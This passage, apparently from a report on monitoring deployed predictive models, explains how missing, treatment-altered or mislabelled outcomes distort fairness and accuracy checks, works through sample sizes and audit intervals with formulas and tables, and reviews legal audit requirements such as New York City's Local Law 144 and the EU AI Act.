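The betting test needs people from both groups, who rarely arrive in pairs. Chugg and colleagues wait until both groups have someone new, and if several people from one group have arrived by then, they bet on the average prediction for those people. The smaller group therefore limits how often they can bet. If a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, 10% of them are in the smaller group, and 10% of each group have the outcome, a test of true positive rates allows about ten bets a month. Averaging over the larger group removes some of the noise, so detecting a gap between 80% and 70% takes roughly half of the 226 bets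 in the earlier example, which is still about a year of data.

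## Outcomes that are missing, altered or mislabelled

Sequential tests limit false alarms, but they do not correct for flaws in the recorded outcomes. An organisation can wait a year for outcomes, run a valid test and still reach the wrong conclusion. Its records may cover only some of the people it scored, its staff may have changed the outcomes by acting on the predictions, or the recorded outcome may measure something other than what the organisation cares about.

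### Outcomes known for only some people

A lender can only learn whether someone repays by lending to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects welfare offices that investigate only the claims a model flags.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in each group would repay. The lender approves 550 people from the first group, of whom 480 repay, and 350 from the second, of whom 300 repay. If repayment is the outcome and approval is the flag, the true positive rate is 480/600 = 80% in the first group and 300/600 = 50% in the second. The lender can't calculate either rate, because it doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It knows only that 87% of borrowers in the first group and 86% in the second repaid, which looks fair.

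The true positive rate calculated from borrowers alone is 100% for both groups, because the lender approved all of them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap between the groups' rates, calculated this way, is always zero whatever the real gap is, so a test on it would never raise an alarm. If another 100 of the second group's rejected applicants became able to repay, the group's true positive rate would fall to 300/700, or 43%, but the lender's repayment records would stay the same.

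Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates based on past borrowers, a practice called reject inference (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). Errors in these estimates can hide a gap. In the example, 300 of the second group's rejected applicants would have repaid. If the lender estimates that only 75 would have, the group's true positive rate appears to be 300/(300 + 75) = 80%, and the gap disappears if the first group's estimate is correct. Such an error is plausible because the estimates are based on borrowers, who differ from the people the lender turns away. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve credit models. Correcting how lenders evaluate their models was more promising, and raised profits by about 8% when lenders used it to decide how many applicants to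 accept.

### Outcomes changed by the response to a prediction

Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 of 5,000 patients, each with a 40% risk of a serious complication, and the other 4,000 each have a 5% risk. Without treatment, 400 flagged and 200 unflagged patients would have the complication, so precision would be 40% and the true positive rate 67%. If staff treat every flagged patient and the treatment prevents half of their complications, only 200 flagged patients have one. Measured precision falls to 20% and the true positive rate to 50%. The model also seems to predict twice the real risk for flagged patients, although it predicted their risk without treatment exactly.

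Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated it with a model whose accuracy never changed. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured true positive rate was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low, in relative terms. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon an accurate model that was helping to save lives.

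Unequal treatment can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose 40% of flagged patients in each of two groups would have a complication if untreated, and treatment halves that risk. If staff treat all the flagged patients in the first group and none in the second, measured precision is 20% in the first and 40% in the second, so the model seems to work worse for the group that gets better care. If the model overestimates risk in the second group, so that only 20% of flagged patients there would have the complication, measured precision is 20% in both groups, which hides the model's worse performance in the second.

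A harmful model can appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose six-month survival is 70% for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without treatment, while for those with fast-growing tumours it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. The new policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. If the groups are equally large, the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because more of the patients it predicted would die sooner now die within six months.

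Calibration would worsen in this example, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours. But worse calibration can also mean that a treatment is working, as in the hospital with the complications. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's outcome, so it was useless for treatment decisions. Interpreting a change in accuracy therefore requires knowing what staff did before the model was deployed and what they do now.

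### Monitoring patients whose treatment did not change

One response is to monitor only patients who received standard care, since the extra treatment could not have changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, explain that this fails for overall performance measures because these patients mostly have low predicted risk, and the mix of patients changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less.

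In the hospital example, the model is wrong about 5% of unflagged patients and 60% of flagged ones. If clinicians treat 80% of the flagged patients, the untreated group consists of 4,000 unflagged and 200 flagged patients, and the model's error rate among them is 7.6%. If clinicians lose confidence in the model and treat only 20%, the untreated group includes 800 flagged patients, and the error rate rises to 14.2%. Monitoring the overall error rate would trigger an alarm even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. Feng and colleagues simulated a shift in trust like this, and an ordinary CUSUM on the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms.

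Precision among untreated flagged patients stays at 40% throughout, and the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who avoid the complication, stays at 95%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend measures like these, which are conditional on the prediction. For a model that produces probabilities, they compare predicted and observed risk at each score, and separately for patients with different recorded characteristics, such as age. This comparison, which they call stratified calibration, also provides the group-level figures that a fairness monitor needs.

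The method depends on one of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without it. Clinicians can easily break this assumption by acting on things they notice that are not in the records. For example, if they treat the 500 of 1,000 flagged patients who look sickest, whose true risk is 60%, and the other 500 have a risk of 20%, precision estimated from the untreated patients is 20% instead of 40%.

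The alternative assumption is that this selection bias stays constant over time at each score. Changes in the measured figure are then accurate even though its level is wrong. For example, a rise in the true figure from 40% to 50% would appear as a rise from 20% to 30% among untreated patients. This assumption fails if clinicians start to rely more on their own judgement, as they may well do when they suspect that the model is failing. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a change coinciding with a fall in performance, the chance of detecting the fall dropped by 30%.

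They built a CUSUM for these conditional measures and tested it at three levels of clinician trust. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, high trust delayed detection because clinicians had treated nearly all of those patients. If clinicians treat 95% of 1,000 flagged patients, only 50 remain for estimating precision. With high trust, a method that gave extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients never detected the change, even though the researchers supplied the true treatment probabilities. Trust mattered much less when the model also deteriorated for low-risk patients, who mostly stay untreated.

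Feng and colleagues also ran past records from a San Francisco hospital through a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and started monitoring it in December 2019. The CUSUM raised an alarm in late 2020. They suggest three possible causes: new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of Covid-19 on health. The example is weak evidence that the method works, because they allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and had no independent confirmation that the model had deteriorated.

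### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several measures for a hypothetical readmission model. After seeing a patient's score, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The researchers applied each of three checks to records of ordinary care and to data in which appointments were assigned partly at random.

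| What the monitor checks | What it needs with records of ordinary care |
|---|---|
| Predictive values for all patients | A preliminary study of how clinicians choose; some chance of either choice for every kind of patient; conditional exchangeability |
| Predictive values in each chosen group | The same, plus a minimum acceptable value for each group |
| Whether predictions are too extreme in any chosen group | Conditional exchangeability and a tolerance |

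In simulations, the patients' true risk rose after the first 500 cases, sometimes for everyone and sometimes for only 35% or 40%. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the check for overly extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting the change. Its advantage was greatest when the change was small or affected fewer patients. A monitor that ignored treatment performed erratically. It was the fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because its measured precision had already dropped when the model went into use.

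Randomising appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, because it gave more patients one, but slowed detection when the change affected patients without one. Feng and colleagues conclude that applying the third check to ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. However, that check is stricter than the other two, so an alarm may mean only that the model was never well calibrated for some small group. Their results come entirely from simulations in which their assumptions held.

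### Records that measure the wrong thing

Outcome data can be complete and unaltered by treatment but still measure the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted patients' medical costs. Black patients tended to receive less care than equally sick White patients, so their costs were lower, by an average of $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

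The model looked fair when judged by cost. In the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this difference would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional check of predictive validity.

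A monitor that tracks cost errors can also miss a gap that opens later. Suppose a clinic closes, and average spending on its patients falls from $10,000 to $8,000 a year although they are just as ill. The model uses last year's bills, so it soon predicts $8,000 correctly and gives these patients lower priority. A chart of cost errors would show at most a temporary change. Amsterdam's subjective label for welfare applications carried a similar risk.

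### Random checks and relabelling

If the missing outcomes exist but nobody has looked for them, an organisation can check a random sample. Suppose a benefits office has 5,000 claims, investigates the 1,000 that were flagged and finds errors in 400. It then checks a random 400 of the other 4,000 and finds errors in 20, or 5%. That implies about 200 missed errors and a true positive rate of 67%, with a 95% range of roughly 59% to 77%. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample, its estimate is based on only about two errors, so the office would need to sample small groups more heavily and weight the results accordingly.

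These checks burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, and a home visit intrudes much more than a second look at a form. An office can start with checks that don't involve the claimant, as long as those checks can detect the errors that matter.

For a lender, the equivalent is to approve some applicants at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those accepted in the usual way. If the usual model would have accepted half of them, and that half defaulted at the usual rate, the other half defaulted at 2.4 times that rate. The lender loses money on such loans, and some borrowers end up with debts they can't repay. Keeping the loans small limits both harms. Excluding the riskiest applicants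 limits them further, but then the lender learns nothing about the people it excludes.

When recorded outcomes are doubtful, independent reviewers can relabel a sample without seeing the score or the original decision. They should judge what the organisation cares about, such as a patient's need for care rather than past bills. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as possible outcomes, and needed only 1,024 patient records to identify the least biased. But a count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, so it may still understate need in a group with poor access to doctors.

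Relabelling is expensive, and small errors matter when outcomes are rare. If 200 of 4,000 unflagged patients have a condition and reviewers wrongly find it in 3% of the other 3,800, relabelling all 4,000 would add 114 false cases. Reviewers also cannot tell from a treated patient's file whether a complication would have happened without the treatment.

### Withholding some scores

A hospital can learn what would have happened without the model's scores by withholding them from clinicians for a random set of patients, called a hold-out set. In the hospital example, withholding scores for 10% of the flagged patients leaves 100 people for estimating precision, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If clinicians would not treat these patients without a score, about 40 of them would have the complication instead of 20. That harm is much harder to justify for a rough estimate if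 the complication is often fatal than if it is nausea.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that hospitals should still consider hold-out sets, because patients who were scored but left untreated are not an adequate substitute, and updating a model on altered outcomes can eventually make it worse for everyone. It finds hold-out sets easier to justify where any one person stands to lose little. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) weighs their use against the principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating them justly. Ansari and colleagues add that the case for withholding a model's predictions weakens once clinicians rely on the model and its use becomes the standard of care.

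Two other options are less burdensome. In a silent trial, which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends before launch, the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the results. This provides a baseline of outcomes unaffected by the model without taking away anything patients already had, although the baseline will go out of date. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a randomised test on a limited number of cases to check only whether predictions are changing outcomes. Teams can repeat the test, and if predictions aren't changing outcomes, they can use ordinary monitoring.

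### Bounds instead of single estimates

Without experiments, a team can still calculate the range of values consistent with its records. In the lending example, anywhere from none to all of the rejected applicants might have repaid, so the true positive rate could be from 52% to 100% in the first group and from 32% to 100% in the second. If the lender has good reason to believe that between a quarter and a half of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, the ranges narrow to 68–81% and 48–65%. The true positive rate is then 3 to 33 points lower in the second group.

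Valdrighi and colleagues derive limits of this kind by reweighting past borrowers to resemble the people the lender rejected. Their analysis assumes no concept shift, so a lender could not rely on it during such a shift, when a monitor may be needed most.

The same approach works for treated patients. Ansari and colleagues use the estimated effect of a treatment to work out how many events would have happened without it. If 200 of 1,000 treated patients have a complication and the treatment prevents half of complications, 400 would have had one without treatment, so the model's precision is 40%. If the treatment might prevent between a third and two-thirds, precision could be between 30% and 60%. The estimated effect is usually the weakest part, because it assumes the records include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can test that from the records alone.

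### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, as the nurses' complaints about the sepsis alerts did in Michigan. A successful appeal also provides a corrected label and often an explanation of what went wrong.

Counts of appeals, however, are a poor measure of differences in error rates between groups. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two groups, and 30 people in one group appeal but only 10 in the other. If all the appeals succeed, they will suggest that the model made three times as many errors in the first group. People in the second group may have less time, less help or less confidence that an appeal will work. People whom a model fails to flag for help may not know that it scored them. Appeals are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating error rates, and a lack of appeals from a group is not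 evidence that the model serves it well.

### Harms that outcomes and predictions cannot show

Staff may treat two groups differently even when the model gives them the same scores. Suppose the hospital model flags 100 patients in each group, all with a true risk of 40%, and staff treat 80 in the first group but only 50 in the second. If treatment halves the risk, 24 patients in the first group have the complication and 30 in the second. Comparing predictions with outcomes then gives a precision of 24% for the first group and 30% for the second, as if the model worked better for the second. Monitoring only untreated patients gives the correct figure of 40% for both, but it doesn't show that six more patients in the second group had the complication because staff treated fewer people in that group.

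In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, groups with equal scores could receive different help. The programme automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, but a doctor considered whether those between the 55th and 97th would benefit. To find out whether equal scores lead to equal help, a health system has to record what staff did after each score and compare the groups.

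Even that comparison leaves out people who never receive a score. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians may consult a model only for certain patients, and that patients may leave a hospital because of how it uses the model. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises a similar question about hiring, where a company could assess fairness among its own applicants or among everyone who applies for similar jobs. If people from one group stop applying because they expect a rejection, the company will have no predictions or outcomes for those people.

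## How often to monitor and audit

How often to run a check depends on how much data arrive, how long the outcomes take, how fast the model's performance can change and how much harm a late alarm would do. A hospital can check every morning whether yesterday's laboratory results arrived, because a broken feed shows up within hours. But it may need more than a year of outcomes to establish that its model has begun to miss more patients in a small group.

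### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose a hospital model scores 5,000 patients a month. One group makes up 10% of them, and 8% of patients have the outcome, both inside and outside the group. The model's true positive rate is 80% outside the group, and the hospital wants to know whether it has fallen below 80% inside it. Only patients with the outcome count towards the true positive rate, so the group contributes just 5,000 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 40 patients a month.

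The number of people with the outcome that the group must contribute is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{k}\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the true positive rate in the group, $p_2$ is the rate for everyone else, and $k$ is the number of people with the outcome outside the group for each one inside it, here 9. The two $z$ values set the risks of error. A two-sided test at the 5% level has $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, $z_\beta = 0.84$. The square of their sum is 7.85.

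If the group's rate has fallen to 70%, then

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.16/9)}{0.10^2} \approx 179$$

which takes about 4.5 months to collect. If it has fallen to 75%, the hospital needs about 644 people, or 16 months. The label delay comes on top, as the last two columns of the table show.

| Group's rate falls to | People with the outcome needed | Months to collect them | With a 30-day label delay | With a 12-month label delay |
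|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 644 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| 70% | 179 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 60% | 51 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| 40% | 13 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 12.3 |

A small fall can do more harm than a large one before it is confirmed, because halving the fall halves the monthly harm but roughly quadruples the time needed to collect the evidence. With a ten-point fall, the model misses four more people in the group each month, or 22 over the 5.5 months it takes to confirm the fall. With a five-point fall, it misses only two more a month, but confirmation takes 17 months, so it misses 34 more people in total.

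Even with an unlimited number of people outside the group, the hospital would still need 165 people from inside it, instead of 179, to detect the ten-point fall. A one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, needs 141 instead of 179, but it cannot detect an improvement.

Comparing the group with its own past takes longer because the past figure is uncertain too. If the reference data contain 200 members of the group with the outcome, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 440 new cases, or 11 months. If the reference data contain 125 or fewer, the hospital cannot reach 80% power to detect that fall, however long it waits.

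The false positive rate is much easier to monitor. The group has 460 members a month without the outcome, and about 430 are enough to detect a rise in its false positive rate from 10% to 15% when everyone else's is 10%. The hospital can therefore check for a five-point change in the false positive rate every month, but it needs over a year to detect a change of that size in the false negative rate.

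### Why more frequent reports do not add evidence

The hospital records about 480 members of the group with the outcome each year, so more frequent reports would each include fewer of them. A weekly report would include about nine, and one more missed patient would lower the true positive rate by 11 points. A monthly report would include 40, and its estimate of the rate would have a margin of error of about 12 points. One month's test has only a 26% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. Even the Veterans Affairs study, which used national data, had few deaths among women in each quarterly evaluation.

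A dashboard that recalculates a twelve-month average every morning has a similar problem. The figure looks current, but each update adds only one or two members of the group and drops about as many.

Frequent checks are still useful for catching large failures. If the group's rate falls to 40%, about 13 people are enough to show it, and a hospital that checks only twice a year would leave the model failing for months. A sequential test works well here because staff don't have to choose in advance how large a fall to look for.

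### Pooling, longer windows and targeted labelling

Hospitals that use the same model can pool their outcomes. Four hospitals like the one in the example would together record 160 members of the group with the outcome each month, enough to detect within four months a five-point fall that happened at all of them. If the rate instead fell by ten points at one hospital and stayed the same at the other three, the pooled fall would be 2.5 points, which would take about 2,400 people, or 15 months, to detect. The affected hospital could detect its ten-point fall from its own data in 4.5 months. Pooling is a good way to find faults with a common source, such as an update from the supplier, but each hospital still needs its own figures.

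The same dilution occurs when an analyst merges several small ethnic groups into one category called "other". A hierarchical model is a compromise. It moves each group's or hospital's estimate towards the average, with the largest shifts where there are few outcomes. This steadies the figures from month to month, but it also makes a real deterioration in a small group look milder than it is until enough outcomes accumulate.

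A longer window contains more outcomes but also more old ones. With three months of data, the hospital can detect a fall of about 12 points with 80% power, and with twelve months a fall of about 6. Both figures assume the fall happened before the window began. If a ten-point fall began three months ago, a twelve-month window shows an average fall of only 2.5 points. The team can watch for both sudden and gradual changes by using both a short window and a long one, as long as it makes each test slightly stricter to account for running two.

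Targeted labelling helps when staff must review files to establish outcomes. Suppose reviewers can read 400 files a month. If they chose files at random, about 40 would come from the group, three of them for people with the outcome, and detecting the ten-point fall would take 56 months. If half the files came from the group, reviewers would find about 16 people with the outcome in the group and 16 outside it each month. The test would then need 290 people with the outcome from each side, because the comparison group is smaller, but it would take only 18 months. Reviewers could find cases faster still by choosing more files with high scores and weighting the results, but they would still need to read some low-scoring files, which contain the cases the model missed.

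Choosing which files to label cannot increase the number of cases that exist. If the hospital already records every readmission, labelling more patients adds nothing, and the group will still have 40 cases a month.

### How fast models deteriorate

Studies differ widely on how quickly models deteriorate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several of them. One study used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland to follow four models over two and a half years. The models, which predict death in hospital at the time of emergency admission, remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. Another study found strong evidence that five models of heart surgery risk deteriorated on British data from 2012 to 2019.

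These results describe average performance across all patients, which can hide a rapid decline in a small group, so they don't establish that a yearly check is enough. The Maryland records also end in 2018, before the pandemic.

How quickly a model appears to deteriorate also depends on the performance measure. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed frequencies. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could have concluded after nine years that performance had not changed. If its doctors used the probabilities to decide on treatment, it would have needed to check calibration much sooner.

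The surgical models at Veterans Affairs are a rough guide to how often to update a model. On average, the researchers recalibrated the mortality model every five years, the pneumonia model every two and a half years and the readmission model every 20 months. The three models used largely the same inputs and patients, yet a single retraining date would have been too early for one or too late for another. Those intervals reflect calibration across the whole population and don't show how often group gaps changed.

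Some changes are much faster, such as those that followed the mammography software upgrade and the first Covid-19 cases. The affected hospitals could not have used studies of average deterioration to work out when to check their models, so an audit schedule needs to include events that trigger an audit as well as fixed dates.

Gradual changes are hard to detect because they start small. Suppose the true positive rate in the example group falls steadily by four points a year. The average fall is two points in the first year, far too small to detect with 480 cases, and six points in the second, just large enough to detect with 80% power. The hospital would therefore need about two years, plus the label delay, to confirm the decline, which would have reached eight points by the end of the second year.

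### Weighing the cost of checks against delay

If each check costs $c$ and a team checks every $T$ months, it spends $c/T$ a month. Suppose harmful changes occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ a month, each does harm worth $h$ a month until someone detects it, and each check detects any change that has already happened. A change is equally likely to begin at any time between two checks, so it lasts $T/2$ months on average before the next one. The expected total cost per month is

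$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval,

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

For example, suppose a full audit costs $20,000, and a harmful change occurs on average once every two years and causes $60,000 of harm a month. Then $\lambda h$ is $2,500 a month and the best interval between audits is four months. Auditing and delay would each cost $5,000 a month, for a total of $10,000, compared with about $16,700 a month for a yearly audit. A $1 automated check should run about once a day.

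Most organisations guess at these inputs, but the square root reduces the effect of errors on the result. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the best interval is half the calculated one, and using the calculated interval costs only 25% more than using the best one.

The cost of a check should include investigating its false alarms. If an automated check costs $1 to run, gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and each false alarm takes $500 of staff time to investigate, the check costs $6 on average and the best interval between checks is about two days.

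The assumption that every check succeeds matters more. If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting the change, the average delay is 1.5 intervals instead of half of one. The formula would then give a shorter interval, but for error rates in small groups, this leaves fewer new outcomes for each check and lowers its chance of detecting the change. No checking schedule can reduce the detection delay below the time needed for labels to arrive and enough outcomes to accumulate.

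Many people will object to putting a price on a missed diagnosis or a needless investigation, so a team can instead do the same calculation by deciding how many hours of staff time it would spend to spare one person that harm. Any interval the team picks implies such a number, even if the team never discusses it.

### A sample schedule

For the hospital with 5,000 patients a month and a 30-day label delay, the arithmetic leads to a schedule like this one.

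| Check | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields, units, plausible ranges and model version | Daily | Faults can appear overnight, and the check is cheap |
| Inputs, scores and selection rates for each group | Weekly | A week brings about 115 members of the group and includes every weekday |
| Sequential tests of error rates and calibration for each group | With each monthly batch of outcomes | No new evidence arrives between batches |
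| Full audit | Every six months, on the past six and the past eighteen months of outcomes | Six months are enough to detect a ten-point fall, and eighteen a five-point fall |
| Extra audit | After a named trigger | The old baseline may no longer apply |

The cost formula gave an interval of four months between audits. The table uses six because four months of outcomes include only about 160 members of the group with the outcome, and the audit needs 179. The weekly check of inputs can detect a large change quickly. With 115 people and a single test, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 31% in the share of people with some feature. Because it repeats the test every week, it should use a stricter limit or a sequential version of the test.

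The daily checks can include a fixed set of test cases. A conventional predictive model gives the same score to the same inputs every time, so any change in those scores means someone has altered the model or the software around it. Language models are harder to check this way because their answers can vary between runs even without an update. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Updates, ordinary variation between runs, or both could explain that result.

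Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, observes that people can audit a deployed system in response to events as well as periodically or continuously. A team should write down the events in advance, because after a change staff may be busy or keen to believe that all is well. For a hospital they would include:

- a new model version or a changed threshold
- new laboratory equipment, coding rules or records software
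- a new clinic or type of patient
- a change in treatment or in who acts on the scores
- an alarm from a sequential test, or a cluster of complaints

Retraining should also prompt an audit, even when it improves overall accuracy. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new data gets worse at cases it used to handle well, such as rare conditions or particular subgroups. The audit should therefore compare the old and new versions on the same labelled patients in each group.

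A full audit can also test the people who review the model's output. Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, gives the example of a clinician who must look at every X-ray an AI system has interpreted (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). A brief glance satisfies the rule, but the hospital does not learn how often reviewers catch serious errors. An auditor could find out by having specialists re-read a sample of the images.

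A lender could use the same schedule, but if defaults take a year to record, its six-monthly audit would cover loans made between 12 and 18 months earlier. It can also track an early sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but must check that the sign predicts default equally well in each group. Otherwise a gap between groups in early missed payments could appear or close without any change in defaults.

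The schedule is also impractical for small organisations. A clinic with 500 patients a month would record four members of the group with the outcome in that time, and would need almost four years to detect a ten-point fall. It would do better to pool data with other clinics and review every missed case. These reviews may reveal a cause, such as a test result that never reached the model, although they cannot establish a rate.

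### Legal and regulatory intervals

Most rules that set an interval set it at a year, and few of them demand a comparison of error rates between groups.

| Rule | Interval | Does it cover group gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, for hiring and promotion tools | An audit within the past year | Yes, in selection or scoring rates by sex and race or ethnicity |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no fixed interval | Only indirectly |
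| Colorado's AI act as passed in 2024, for decisions such as hiring and lending | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Yes, as discrimination, with no set measure |
| US bank guidance of 2011 on model risk | Ongoing monitoring and a review at least yearly | No, only performance |
| EU Medical Device Regulation as adopted in 2017 | A safety report every one or two years for most devices above the lowest risk class | No, only safety and performance |
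| General US rules on medical devices | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions when they occur | No |

A yearly audit would be a weak safeguard for the group in the hospital example. If the true positive rate fell by five points just after one audit, the next audit would have a 68% chance of detecting the fall from the year's 480 cases. If the rate fell halfway through the year, the average fall over the year would be 2.5 points, and the chance of detecting it would be only 24%. An audit would almost certainly detect a ten-point fall that lasted all year, but by then the model would have missed 48 more people in the group. For a lender that needs twelve months to record a default, a yearly audit of completed outcomes could not examine the past year's loans.

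The Colorado act required employers, lenders and other users of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment each year and after any substantial modification, and to review each system yearly for discrimination. Combining a yearly date with a trigger is better than using a date alone, but this trigger covers only deliberate changes to the system, not changes in the population. In 2025, legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 to leave time to renegotiate its terms, so organisations should check the statute before treating the 2024 duties as current law.

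The 2011 bank guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fits the arithmetic better. It told banks to set the frequency of monitoring according to the type of model, the availability of new data and the size of the risk, and to review models at least once a year. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told community banks that it did not require them to validate models every year, so the 2011 text is no longer a reliable guide to what supervisors expect. Separate laws cover discrimination in lending, so a bank could follow this guidance fully without comparing groups.

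### Evidence from New York City

New York City's law is the best test of yearly audits in practice because it has applied since July 2023 and requires employers to publish summaries. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. These audits cover about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

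Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a separate search in which students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website. They checked 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found audit reports for 14 and notices to applicants for 12. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software counts as a covered tool. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool. The study behind these figures, *Null Compliance* (2024), takes its title from this uncertainty.

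The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own agency had found one.

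The published audits are also a poor record of change over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they gave no evidence about the intervening year. Employers or auditors often overwrote the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without a version number, a reader could not tell whether a selection rate changed because of a change in the applicants or a new version of the tool.

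The law uses either each group's selection rate or the share of the group that scores above the median. Both can be calculated without waiting for outcome labels, but neither shows whether the tool rejects more good candidates from one group than another. The law also sets no limit on the difference between groups, so an employer can publish a selection rate for one group that is half the rate for another and still comply.

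Even comparing selection rates requires enough people in each group. Suppose an employer screens 5,000 applicants a year, 10% of them from one group, and selects 20% of everyone else. Detecting a selection rate of 16% in that group, the four-fifths rule's threshold, takes about 750 of its members, or 18 months of applications. The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. That is sensible for this employer, because such a group would have fewer than 100 people a year. But for an employer with 100,000 applicants, the same rule could exclude a group of 1,900, which is more than enough to detect that difference. A minimum number of people would therefore work better than a minimum share.

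Missing group data add more uncertainty than chance does in many of these audits. Some applicants' sex or race was unknown in 83% of the audits, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each result. For example, if 20 of 100 known members of a group were selected, and another 50 applicants of unknown race might all belong to it, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 47%. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed their missing data could fall below four-fifths. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Persuading more applicants to state their race would narrow the range, but repeating the audit more often would not.

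### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act (in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The monitoring plan must be proportionate to the risks, but the article sets no interval or sample size. Providers must use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's other requirements. These include *Article 13*, which requires instructions for use to describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A regulator could reasonably conclude that providers must monitor performance for those groups, but the Act does not prescribe a measure of the gap between them.

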